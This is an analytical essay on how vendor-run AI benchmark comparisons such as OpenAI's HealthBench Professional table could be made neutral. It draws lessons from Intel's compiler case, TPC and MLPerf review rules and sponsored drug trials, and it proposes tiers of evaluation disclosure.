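In December 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, filed a complaint against Intel, the dominant maker of PC processors. Part of the complaint concerned Intel's compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), Intel introduced a new version of the compiler in 2003, shortly before its rival AMD released a strong new processor. Software built with that version ran more slowly on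 other companies' chips.

Such software could behave differently depending on who made the processor. It might use a faster algorithm or a set of advanced instructions on an Intel chip, but not use those instructions on an AMD chip that supported them.

Several benchmarking organisations then adopted tests containing software built with Intel's compiler. The FTC alleged that Intel never told them about the change. Even a careful tester using identical settings could get results that favoured Intel, because the bias was in a component Intel had supplied. An independent rerun of HealthBench Professional has a similar limitation, because it still uses OpenAI's grader.

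Intel settled without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 29 October 2010 and in force for ten years, required Intel to tell compiler customers when its software reserved an optimisation for Intel chips. If the optimisation used instructions that competitors' chips also supported, Intel had to name the instruction sets. It also had to offer up to $10 million to customers who had relied on its statements and wanted to rebuild their software with another company's compiler.

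Under the order, Intel had to warn that the benchmark software "may have been optimized for performance only on Intel microprocessors" whenever it compared its processors with compatible ones or quoted any benchmark score. It also had to advise buyers to consult other tests. In advertisements too small for the full notice, Intel could give a web address instead.

The compiler disclosure was more useful than the benchmark notice. A programmer who learned that the compiler ignored certain instructions on AMD chips could override it or switch compilers. The benchmark notice had the same wording for every test, whether or not the compiler had affected the result, so buyers couldn't tell how much of Intel's lead to discount. A line under OpenAI's table warning that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models would have the same weakness.

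### The SYSmark dispute

The notice named SYSmark, a test of office computers, as an example of a performance test. Less than eight months later, in June 2011, news broke that three chip companies had left the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), the consortium that publishes SYSmark.

AMD (2011) announced its resignation and refused to endorse the new version, SYSmark 2012. According to TechSpot, AMD's marketing chief complained that much of the score came from compressing files and recognising text in scanned pages, which ordinary users rarely do. AMD also wanted graphics processing to count for more.

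Walton (2011), in *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*, reproduced the companies' statements. VIA, a small processor maker, objected that the tests did not reflect real use. Nvidia gave no reason. In their statements, neither AMD nor VIA accused BAPCo of favouring Intel, though TechSpot presented the departures as a protest against pro-Intel bias.

BAPCo replied that every member had one vote, that AMD had voted for more than 80% of the development milestones, and that the consortium had supported all of AMD's proposals. It denied AMD's claim that it had threatened to expel the company. After the departures, BAPCo's members still included Dell, Microsoft, Samsung and Intel, but Intel was the only one that made x86 processors, the standard type for PCs.

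BAPCo's voting figures don't settle the dispute. AMD may have objected to the milestones it voted against, and a company with one vote can lose every vote that matters to it. But AMD wasn't neutral either. Walton pointed out that AMD's new chips easily beat Intel's at graphics, so a test that gave graphics more weight would have helped AMD.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose processor A scores 110 on office work and 80 on graphics, while processor B scores 100 and 120:

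| Weight of office work | Weight of graphics | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 107 | 102 |
| 50% | 50% | 95 | 110 |

Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, since the right one depends on what people do with their computers. Walton did find one concrete weakness in SYSmark 2012. It used Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6, although newer versions of both browsers were already out and used the graphics processor. The old versions would have hidden some of AMD's advantage, but they may simply reflect a two-year development cycle.

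BAPCo also accused AMD of breaking its confidentiality agreement. If the members who knew how the score worked were not allowed to explain it, buyers had to decide which interested party to believe.

### Full disclosure for database systems

Database and server companies set up a much more open benchmarking process through the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body. Its best-known benchmark, TPC-C, measures how many transactions a system can process per minute. The company that submits a result, called the test sponsor, usually tests a system it wants to sell.

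For benchmarks such as TPC-C, TPC (2024) requires the sponsor to submit a full disclosure report on the day it announces a result. The report includes source code, configuration files and an auditor's letter. Together with the supporting files, it must be detailed enough for another TPC member to recreate the result. Other companies are allowed to use the tuning methods it describes in their own TPC tests, so a vendor that finds a better configuration can't keep it secret from its rivals for long.

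Before publication, an auditor certified by the TPC must confirm that the result follows the rules. New auditors normally pass an exam and serve an apprenticeship. The sponsor chooses the auditor from the TPC's list and pays the fee, which is a conflict of interest, but competitors can check the auditor's work. For 60 days after publication, any member may challenge any part of the result. A technical board examines the challenge and the member companies vote.

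If a result is found to have broken the rules, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) withdraws it and gives the reason in its public list. The sponsor must then stop using the result in marketing. A sponsor can also withdraw its own result, but this does not stop a review already under way. If the deviation from the rules is insignificant, the sponsor can keep the result if it publishes an explanation within 30 days, including an estimate of the effect on the score.

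The rule most relevant to AI vendors covers tests of a competitor's product without its permission. The sponsor can't publicise such a result for 60 days, while members review it privately. Members may challenge the result for breaking the rules or because the sponsor did not make "a good faith effort to achieve an optimal result". Under a rule like this, Anthropic could have examined how OpenAI ran Claude on HealthBench Professional, and objected to the settings, before OpenAI published the score.

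### Policed by competitors

The most prominent test of the TPC's system came in 2000. At the launch of Windows 2000 in February, Microsoft presented a record TPC-C score for its database, SQL Server, running on 12 Compaq servers. The score beat those of expensive machines from IBM and Sun, and Microsoft executives used it in presentations for months.

Then someone noticed that the database could not update primary keys, the fields that identify each record, when the data was spread over several servers. The TPC decided that the result broke its rules and that Microsoft would have to redo the tests. Linux Today's *TPC benchmarking group withdraws Microsoft SQL rating* reported that the TPC refused to name the challenger. In Computerworld New Zealand's *Benchmarking Group Withdraws Microsoft SQL Rating*, Microsoft said that the missing feature had made no material difference to performance.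 Microsoft added the feature and reran the tests, and the TPC had posted the new results by late July, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (2000).

The ruling affected other companies too. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (2000) reported that IBM had to add the same feature to its own database before submitting a result. In the month after the ruling, ten more results disappeared from the list, all from tests of Oracle and Sybase databases. Some press reports had suggested that Oracle was behind the original challenge. If so, the challenge ended up hurting Oracle as well.

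The analyst Jonathan Eunice told Computerworld, "You are policed by your competitors." Competitors have the expertise and motive to find mistakes that an auditor misses. But some of the ten withdrawn results dated from 1996. If they had the same defect, which seems likely, competitors had missed it or left it unchallenged for four years.

The TPC's current rules also have gaps. Once a result has passed its review period, members can reopen it only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with price or availability. A withdrawn result stays on the public list for 120 days, and after that only members can look it up. Fines for major violations range from $500 to $10,000, which are trivial sums for a large vendor, though the TPC can also publicise a violation or expel a member.

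Companies can also bypass the process. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (January 2021) reported that Nvidia had changed the database queries in a TPC benchmark and published the results. The chairman of the benchmark's committee objected that a company must run the official software unmodified or ask the TPC to approve the changes first. The TPC can protect its name and complain publicly, but it can't stop a company from running a modified test.

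The system has lasted, however. The Telecommunications Technology Association's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2026), which covers a South Korean database, is dated 20 August 2026.

### MLPerf and the right to publish

MLPerf applies a similar approach to AI hardware. Its benchmarks measure how quickly computer systems train or run AI models, so they compare chips and servers, not the quality of a chatbot's advice. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reported that 27 organisations submitted results to one round in September 2025.

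MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, collects each system's description, code and logs, including logs that show whether the model's answers were accurate enough. A program checks that the package is complete and valid. The other submitters then review it, and the *Submission Guidelines* require the company to answer the reviewers' questions and fix any problems. If a submission is audited, the auditor also checks that the hardware and software match what the company declared (*MLPerf Audit Guidelines*).

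MLCommons can exclude an entry that reviewers consider deceptive if two thirds of the submitters vote to do so. This threshold makes it harder for a few rivals to remove a good result, but a deceptive entry can also survive if its owner has enough allies. In its rules, MLCommons urges reviewers to settle disagreements directly with the submitter and not to litigate details to disqualify a competitor.

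MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow people to quote MLPerf scores that haven't been through this review, but require them to disclose that the scores are unverified. Under the same rule, AI vendors would have to label most of the scores in their launch announcements as unverified.

In both systems, companies mostly submit results for their own products. This avoids the main problem with OpenAI's table, in which one vendor ran everyone's models. Each company has a strong incentive to find the best settings for its own system and to check that its rivals stayed within the rules. But all of them may tune their systems to the benchmark at the expense of ordinary use.

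Outsiders can't always fill the gaps, because some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Database specialists call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a researcher whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly. Some AI companies set similar terms, including the hosting provider that Stenstrom and colleagues could not name. When a vendor publishes its own results but forbids others to publish theirs, buyers see only the vendor's.

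### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has better statistics on how sponsors affect results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were more likely than independent ones to report that the treatment worked (risk ratio 1.27) and to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.34). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

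Sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment, so a standard checklist would not have revealed the difference. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, since companies presumably spend money on drugs they expect to work.

That explanation fails when two companies test the same pair of drugs and each finds its own to be better. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found this pattern in head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotics. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports reviewed, and 90% of those favoured the sponsor's drug. The paper's title begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and at most two of those three claims can be true if a single ranking exists.

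Heres and colleagues looked for sources of bias in how the companies had designed and reported the trials. One was the dose. A rival's drug looks ineffective if patients get too little of it and hard to tolerate if they get too much, or if doctors raise the dose too quickly. A trial also puts the rival's drug at a disadvantage if it recruits patients who have already failed to improve on it. Finally, a sponsor can measure several outcomes and emphasise the one on which its own drug did best.

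The choice of comparator has a similar effect. It is much easier for a new drug to beat a placebo than the best existing treatment. ChatGPT for Clinicians also had an easier comparison, because OpenAI's table includes no rival clinical products.

### Registration and shared data

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. The registration includes the main outcome, so readers can see whether the published paper emphasises a different one. Registration also leaves a public record of trials that the sponsor never publishes.

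Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government before and after 2000, when the public trial register opened. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 earlier trials and 2 of the 25 later ones. Registration probably explains part of this drop, but better standard care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit. These government-funded trials are also only indirect evidence about company-sponsored ones.

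Finding mistakes in a trial's analysis requires the data, even if the trial was registered. In 2001, a paper on Study 329, a company-sponsored trial, reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was effective and well tolerated in adolescents. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, using the company's internal reports and individual patient records. They found that paroxetine had worked no better than a placebo and had caused more harm. Their reanalysis, which is similar to regrading a model's answers, would have been impossible with only the published averages.

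### Where the comparison with AI fails

Study 329 was still worth correcting after 14 years because doctors were still prescribing the same drug. AI models change far too quickly for such a late correction to be useful, and even the TPC's 60 days would be a long time. GPT-5.4's version name is dated 5 March 2026, and OpenAI published its HealthBench Professional table in April. If OpenAI had run every rival's model on 5 March and then waited 60 days, it could not have published the table until May.

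Full disclosure is also riskier for AI benchmarks than for hardware benchmarks. A vendor can study the TPC-C specification for years, but its system still has to process the transactions. A language model trained on the test questions and rubrics may just reproduce the expected answers. Publishing every answer and grade from a secret test could make it useless for testing later models. This is a good reason to keep some questions secret, but it doesn't apply to HealthBench Professional, which is already public.

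Hardware benchmarks also rely on the tested system staying the same. The TPC requires sponsors to put the system on sale within six months, and a sceptical buyer can then order the same servers and software. Nobody can buy the tested version of ChatGPT for Clinicians in this way, because OpenAI can change the product at any time. The answers from the original run therefore matter even more than a TPC disclosure report does.

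AI comparisons are much easier to check by repeating them than drug trials or hardware benchmarks are. Repeating a drug trial takes years and exposes patients to risk, and repeating Microsoft's record required a dozen servers. Repeating an AI comparison can require only sending 525 questions to a model that is still on sale.

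## Disclosures that would allow a neutral comparison

Most of the doubts about OpenAI's HealthBench Professional table concern the original answers, and outsiders who rerun the benchmark get only new ones. Eight kinds of disclosure would settle many of these doubts. Some take an afternoon to prepare, while others raise problems of secrecy and privacy.

### What to publish and what it settles

The most valuable disclosure is the full answer each system gave to each question, with its grade. For OpenAI's table, that would be 3,675 answers from seven AI systems, plus the physicians' answers. Anyone could then look for blanks, regrade the answers and compare the systems question by question. The answers would not show how OpenAI obtained them, so if Claude's answers lacked detail, a reader couldn't tell whether Claude knew too little medicine or ran at low reasoning effort.

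To show whether two models ran under the same conditions, the issuer has to publish the model version, run date and inference settings. The date matters because vendors redirect model names to newer versions without notice, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, so the same name in two papers six months apart may refer to two different models. A software environment can also change while its name stays the same, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi want a digest, a code computed from the environment's contents that changes if anything in it changes. These disclosures don't show which other settings the issuer tried first.

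The issuer should publish the exact prompt that each system received for each item, including any standing instructions, and the rule that turned a conversation into that prompt. Readers can then spot dropped context and extra instructions, but they would need further tests to find out whether the wording suits one model better than another.

A grader's configuration consists of its model version, prompt, reasoning effort and the rule for combining its judgments. Its transcripts record the verdict on each criterion and the reason it gave. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, also calls for evidence that an AI grader is accurate, self-consistent and in agreement with human graders. These disclosures help readers find grading mistakes. But a grader's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and its transcripts can't show what another grader would have decided.

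Confidence intervals show how much a score could vary by chance. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) would require one for every score, calculated by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score many times on random resamples of the items. The issuer should also report the number of runs and the score of each, so that readers can see whether it published an average or the best of five. Readers still cannot detect a run that the issuer omitted.

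If the issuer adjusts scores for length, it should also publish the unadjusted scores and each system's average answer length. For HealthBench Professional, readers could use these two numbers to recalculate a system's score at any other adjustment rate and check whether OpenAI's rate determines which of two models ranks higher. Clinicians would still need to judge whether the longer answers were more useful.

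Issuers often leave out how they selected questions, though it is easy to describe. Readers need to know how many candidate questions there were, what filter the issuer applied, which models it used for filtering, and how it weighted the remaining questions. The issuer should also publish how the models scored on the discarded questions, because readers can't work that out from the weights. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe "silent subsetting", in which evaluators run only part of a benchmark to save money and don't mention it. Running fewer tasks is sensible, since a full run of SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and can cost thousands of dollars per model, but the issuer should list the items used in each run.

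Finally, the issuer should state its retry rule and report the number of failed runs for each system by type, such as blank answers, timeouts, safety-filter refusals and answers cut off at the token limit. These counts would reveal problems like MDIA's blank answers, but they would not show whether the operator worked as hard to fix a rival's failures as its own.

### One complete record

This invented record contains what a reader would need for one answer. The question is again about warfarin and ibuprofen.

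| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | No. 17, test version 1.2, weight 1 |
| Reason for selection | The issuer's previous model scored below 50 on it |
| Conversation | A patient on warfarin mentions a sore back; the assistant asks how long it has hurt; the patient says two days and asks about ibuprofen |
| Text sent to the model | All three messages, unchanged, after a standing instruction of 41 words (full text attached) |
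| Model | Model A, version of 5 March 2026, through its vendor's own interface |
| Run | 14 April 2026; medium effort; limit of 8,000 tokens; web search on |
| Attempts | First attempt timed out after 120 seconds; second attempt succeeded |
| Retry rule | Up to three retries after a connection error, none after a complete answer |
| Answer | 2,600 characters (full text and search log attached); the model stopped by itself |
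| Grader | Grader G, version of 10 February 2026, low effort, one verdict per criterion (prompt attached) |
| Warns about bleeding | Met, 5 of 5 points |
| Suggests paracetamol | Met, 3 of 3 points |
| Tells the patient to call the clinic | Not met, 0 of 2 points; reason: "recommends a blood test but does not mention the clinic" |
| Score | 80.0 before the length adjustment, 78.2 after |

A sceptical reader would probably question the last criterion first. A patient usually has to contact the clinic to get a blood test, so a doctor might well award the 2 points, which would raise the unadjusted score from 80 to 100. On a test of 525 items, this one verdict changes the average by only 0.04 points. But if the grader were equally strict about one company's phrasing throughout the test, the average could change by several points.

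The reader might also check how the operator handled timeouts. If the operator gave Model A a second attempt after a timeout, the records should show that rival models got one after their timeouts too.

### Formats that can carry the records

Vendors can use an existing format for these disclosures. Test software such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, already logs its runs, and these logs can include every item. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common file format for results, with converters for the logs of Inspect and two other widely used programs. One file records who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings and the scores. A second, optional file holds the prompts, answers and grades for each item, and can include an agent's tool calls. If an evaluator doesn't know a setting, the format marks it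 as missing instead of filling in a default.

The project's public repository held results for 22,235 models by May 2026. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, only add a visible correction, so a vendor couldn't quietly replace an embarrassing score. The repository also keeps conflicting scores side by side. Its records can show both 63.7 and 48.8 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the exam benchmark MMLU, a gap caused by different test software.

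The format has no label for scores that a vendor reports for its rivals' models. If someone uploaded OpenAI's score for Claude, "third-party" would be the closest fit, and readers might think the score was independent. A separate label for scores from competitors would fix this.

The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues display such records alongside the benchmark's documentation, and flag missing settings and conflicting scores. Vendors may fill in only part of a card, which encourages adoption but also makes it easy to leave awkward fields blank. The cards also omit steps that precede a run, such as pilot tests, so they wouldn't show whether a vendor had tried several setups before the official run. Reuel and colleagues leave these steps to preregistration, as with drug trials.

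Many items in STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, would also suit HealthBench Professional, including the number of runs, results under alternative conditions, any changes to the grader model, and whether anyone compared it with human graders. STREAM has no item on how a developer ran its rivals' models because it is meant for developers' reports on their own models. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist focuses more on whether a test works, for example whether an agent could access the answer key. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found limitations in how all ten reported results.

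Official guidance is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The draft proposes voluntary guidance on language-model benchmarks, starting with how to define a test's purpose and choose a benchmark that fits it. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, but it has continued to issue related drafts. The latest, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

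Governments have also worked on this through a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first guidance document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, NAAIMES (2026), doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, and for tests of agents it refers readers to the NIST draft and other sources. It would therefore give a vendor little guidance on writing a fair benchmark.

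### Objections to publishing

Published test items may end up in training data, which is a good reason not to publish a secret test in full. But secrecy protects a test less than it seems to. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a model through its vendor's interface sends the vendor every question, which it may log. An issuer that tests its rivals this way has already given them the questions, though not the rubrics. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing at least one example item, which would show readers what the test is like at very little risk. The issuer could release the rest when it retires the test.

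Privacy is a harder problem because a rare disease, an age and a small town can together identify a patient without a name. A model's answer often repeats such details, so the issuer has to check the answers as well as the questions. For HealthBench Professional, publishing the answers probably adds little risk, since the conversations are already public and the answers rarely add facts about a patient. For a test built on hospital records, the issuer should publish the scores and verdicts but keep the text private.

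A rival's terms of use may also restrict what an issuer can publish, and some forbid benchmarking. An issuer that has published a rival's score has presumably decided that testing was allowed, but publishing the full answers may be a separate legal question. The simplest solution is to ask the rival for permission. A rival that suspects the issuer of running its model badly has a good reason to agree. If it refuses, the issuer can report the refusal and still publish its own model's answers.

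A few hundred published answers are not much use for training a competing model, though vendors may fear this. To train a small model to imitate GPT-4o, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) used answers to 10,000 instructions, about 19 times the number of tasks in HealthBench Professional. A competitor who wants more answers can usually buy them from the vendor. The fear is more reasonable for agents, because a long transcript shows how a model plans and recovers from mistakes, and for products that nobody can query automatically.

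Hidden reasoning and product instructions can be trade secrets. Readers can check most comparisons without the hidden reasoning because the grader scores only the final answer, but the number of reasoning tokens would be useful. For product instructions, Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the text, which works like the digest of a software environment. OpenAI could publish the hash of the instructions behind ChatGPT for Clinicians without revealing them, and an auditor who later saw the instructions could confirm that they were the ones from April. Until then, readers would not know what the instructions contain.

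The last objection is cost. If each record is 20 kilobytes, all 3,675 records for OpenAI's table would be about 75 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Checking them for private details would cost more, because at two minutes per record it would take one person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. A company launching a medical product across the United States can easily afford that. A university group might not be able to, so it seems fair to expect more disclosure from vendors.

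### Partial measures

An issuer that can't publish everything has other options, which differ in how much readers have to take on trust:

| Measure | What becomes possible to check | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Item scores without text | Paired comparisons and subgroups | The answers and the grading |
| Each rival sees its own model's answers | Whether the issuer ran that model properly | That the rival would speak up |
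| A third party sees everything | Whatever the third party examines | The third party, and any cuts to its report |
| Secret questions, public design | What the test is supposed to measure | The questions and the run |
| Independent rerun | Current models under known settings | The issuer's questions and, usually, its grader |
| Graders from several vendors | Whether the ranking depends on the grader | The run, and errors that all graders share |
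| Embedded assessors | Internal records, within an agreed scope | The scope and any cuts to the report |

Item scores are much more useful if the issuer also discloses each answer's length, the reason the model stopped and the number of retries, none of which reveals any text. Lengths of zero would have identified MDIA's 20 blank answers and the blank answers that earned full marks on τ-bench.

The issuer could show each rival its own model's answers a week before publication, as a faster version of the TPC's 60-day review for database benchmarks. This raises few legal problems, because the answers come from the rival's own model. Rivals would probably report only the mistakes that hurt them, but those mistakes are the main worry when a competitor issues the comparison.

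METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has used the third-party approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose before it wrote a public report. A third party could handle benchmark answers in the same way and publish the number of blank answers and the scores from another grader. Each company can keep details out of the public report, though, which is a drawback.

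Truong and colleagues model their proposal for secret questions with a public design on the SAT, the American college admission test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST started a programme of this kind for AI in July 2026. The programme uses data that models haven't seen and, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, will begin with models that handle both images and text.

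Keeping a test's questions secret suits NIST much better than it suits a vendor. If OpenAI kept the questions secret, it would be the only competitor that could study them, which was the original problem with FrontierMath. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to examine, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. A secret question set therefore makes a comparison more neutral only if someone without a competing model holds it.

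Independent reruns and mixed panels of graders work best together. Someone could rerun the six general-purpose models in OpenAI's table, if their vendors still offer them, and have models from three companies grade the answers. This would test most of the table without OpenAI's help.

The newest option is to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will do this. They will study the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether the models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards around them. They are unlikely to check HealthBench Professional, but the terms of the arrangement suggest what a benchmark assessor could do.

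Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff can read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. With similar access, a benchmark assessor could find out how many setups a vendor tried before the one it published. This would be more convincing evidence than any file the vendor could release. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for confidential details to be removed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI turned down.

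Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency". Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes two of the conditions: OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

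Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. For a benchmark audit, internal messages would matter less than a complete log of runs, which a company can share more easily.

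### Evaluators who have clients

Private evaluators have interests of their own. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on its leaderboards. Bansal and Maini show that its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI released in October with the AI centre at NIST, a US government agency. Working with the government provides some oversight but doesn't remove Scale AI's commercial ties to the developers it ranks.

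Bansal and Maini worry about more than deliberate favouritism. If the same experts write a client's training data and later grade its model, they may prefer that model because it writes the way they do. To simulate this, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the experts of two data companies. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, and then had both stand-ins compare the two copies on 805 requests:

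| Grader | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Both graders saw the same answers, so the difference of nearly 12 points comes from the graders. The results don't show which grader was more accurate. They are also better evidence about AI graders than about human experts, who may not pass on their habits as readily. Bansal and Maini say they did not see such an effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

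Nonprofits depend on AI companies too. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it model access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator that relies on such access might hesitate to publish harsh findings. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

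Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring any conflicts of interest and separate staff who serve clients from staff who grade. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These are sensible steps, but evaluators with clients should publish the same records as vendors.

### A minimum, a fuller and a complete set

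| Set | What the issuer publishes |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Financial interests; model versions, run dates and settings; prompts and the flattening rule; grader configuration; standard errors and number of runs; scores without the length adjustment, and average lengths; how it selected items; failures by type and the retry rule |
| Fuller | The minimum, plus the score, length, stopping reason and retries for every item in every run; the verdict on each criterion; item weights and subject labels |
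| Complete | The fuller set, plus full answers, grader transcripts, tool logs and the models' scores on discarded questions |

The minimum disclosures would fit on a few pages. They reveal no test questions or patient details, so few of the objections apply to them, and a vendor can publish a hash of secret product instructions instead of the text. A vendor that publishes a comparison with its rivals has no good excuse for withholding them. The flattening rule and the failure counts probably deserve priority, because a fault in either can lower a model's score by several points and readers can't see it in the average.

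The fuller set allows paired comparisons, which readers need to judge small gaps such as GPT-5.4's lead over Claude. It also contains no text, so it suits secret tests. Its main drawback is the work of putting the data into a usable format, which the converters for Every Eval Ever reduce.

Only the complete set allows regrading, which is the best way to check whether a vendor's grader favours the vendor. When the questions are already public and a vendor claims to have beaten its competitors, as OpenAI did in April 2026, it should publish this set. If OpenAI released only one more thing, it should be the full answers of ChatGPT for Clinicians, because nobody can produce them again. For a secret test, a reasonable compromise is to publish the fuller set and give the complete one to a third party that has no competing model.

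### What disclosure cannot repair

A comparison can run every model under the same conditions, with complete records, and still use a badly chosen task. HealthBench Professional favours hard cases, so a hospital that mostly wants help with routine letters might be better served by a model other than the top scorer, however carefully OpenAI ran the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark issuers define what they want to measure, choose representative items and justify the claim that the score measures it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says of safety tests that a claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

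Records of a test also show little about training aimed at it. A vendor can train its model on thousands of questions in the same style without using any of the test's own, and the published answers will look good. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark's result if their measure of contamination reached 0.40. That rule should help with copied questions, but probably not with new ones written in the same style.

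A better check is to have outsiders write new questions after the model's release. Suppose clinicians with no ties to OpenAI wrote 525 new tasks of the same kind. If ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 52 on them instead of 59, while Claude still scored 47, its lead would shrink from 12 points to 5. With a standard error of 2.3 points for each score and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems, that 7-point drop would be just large enough to be statistically significant.
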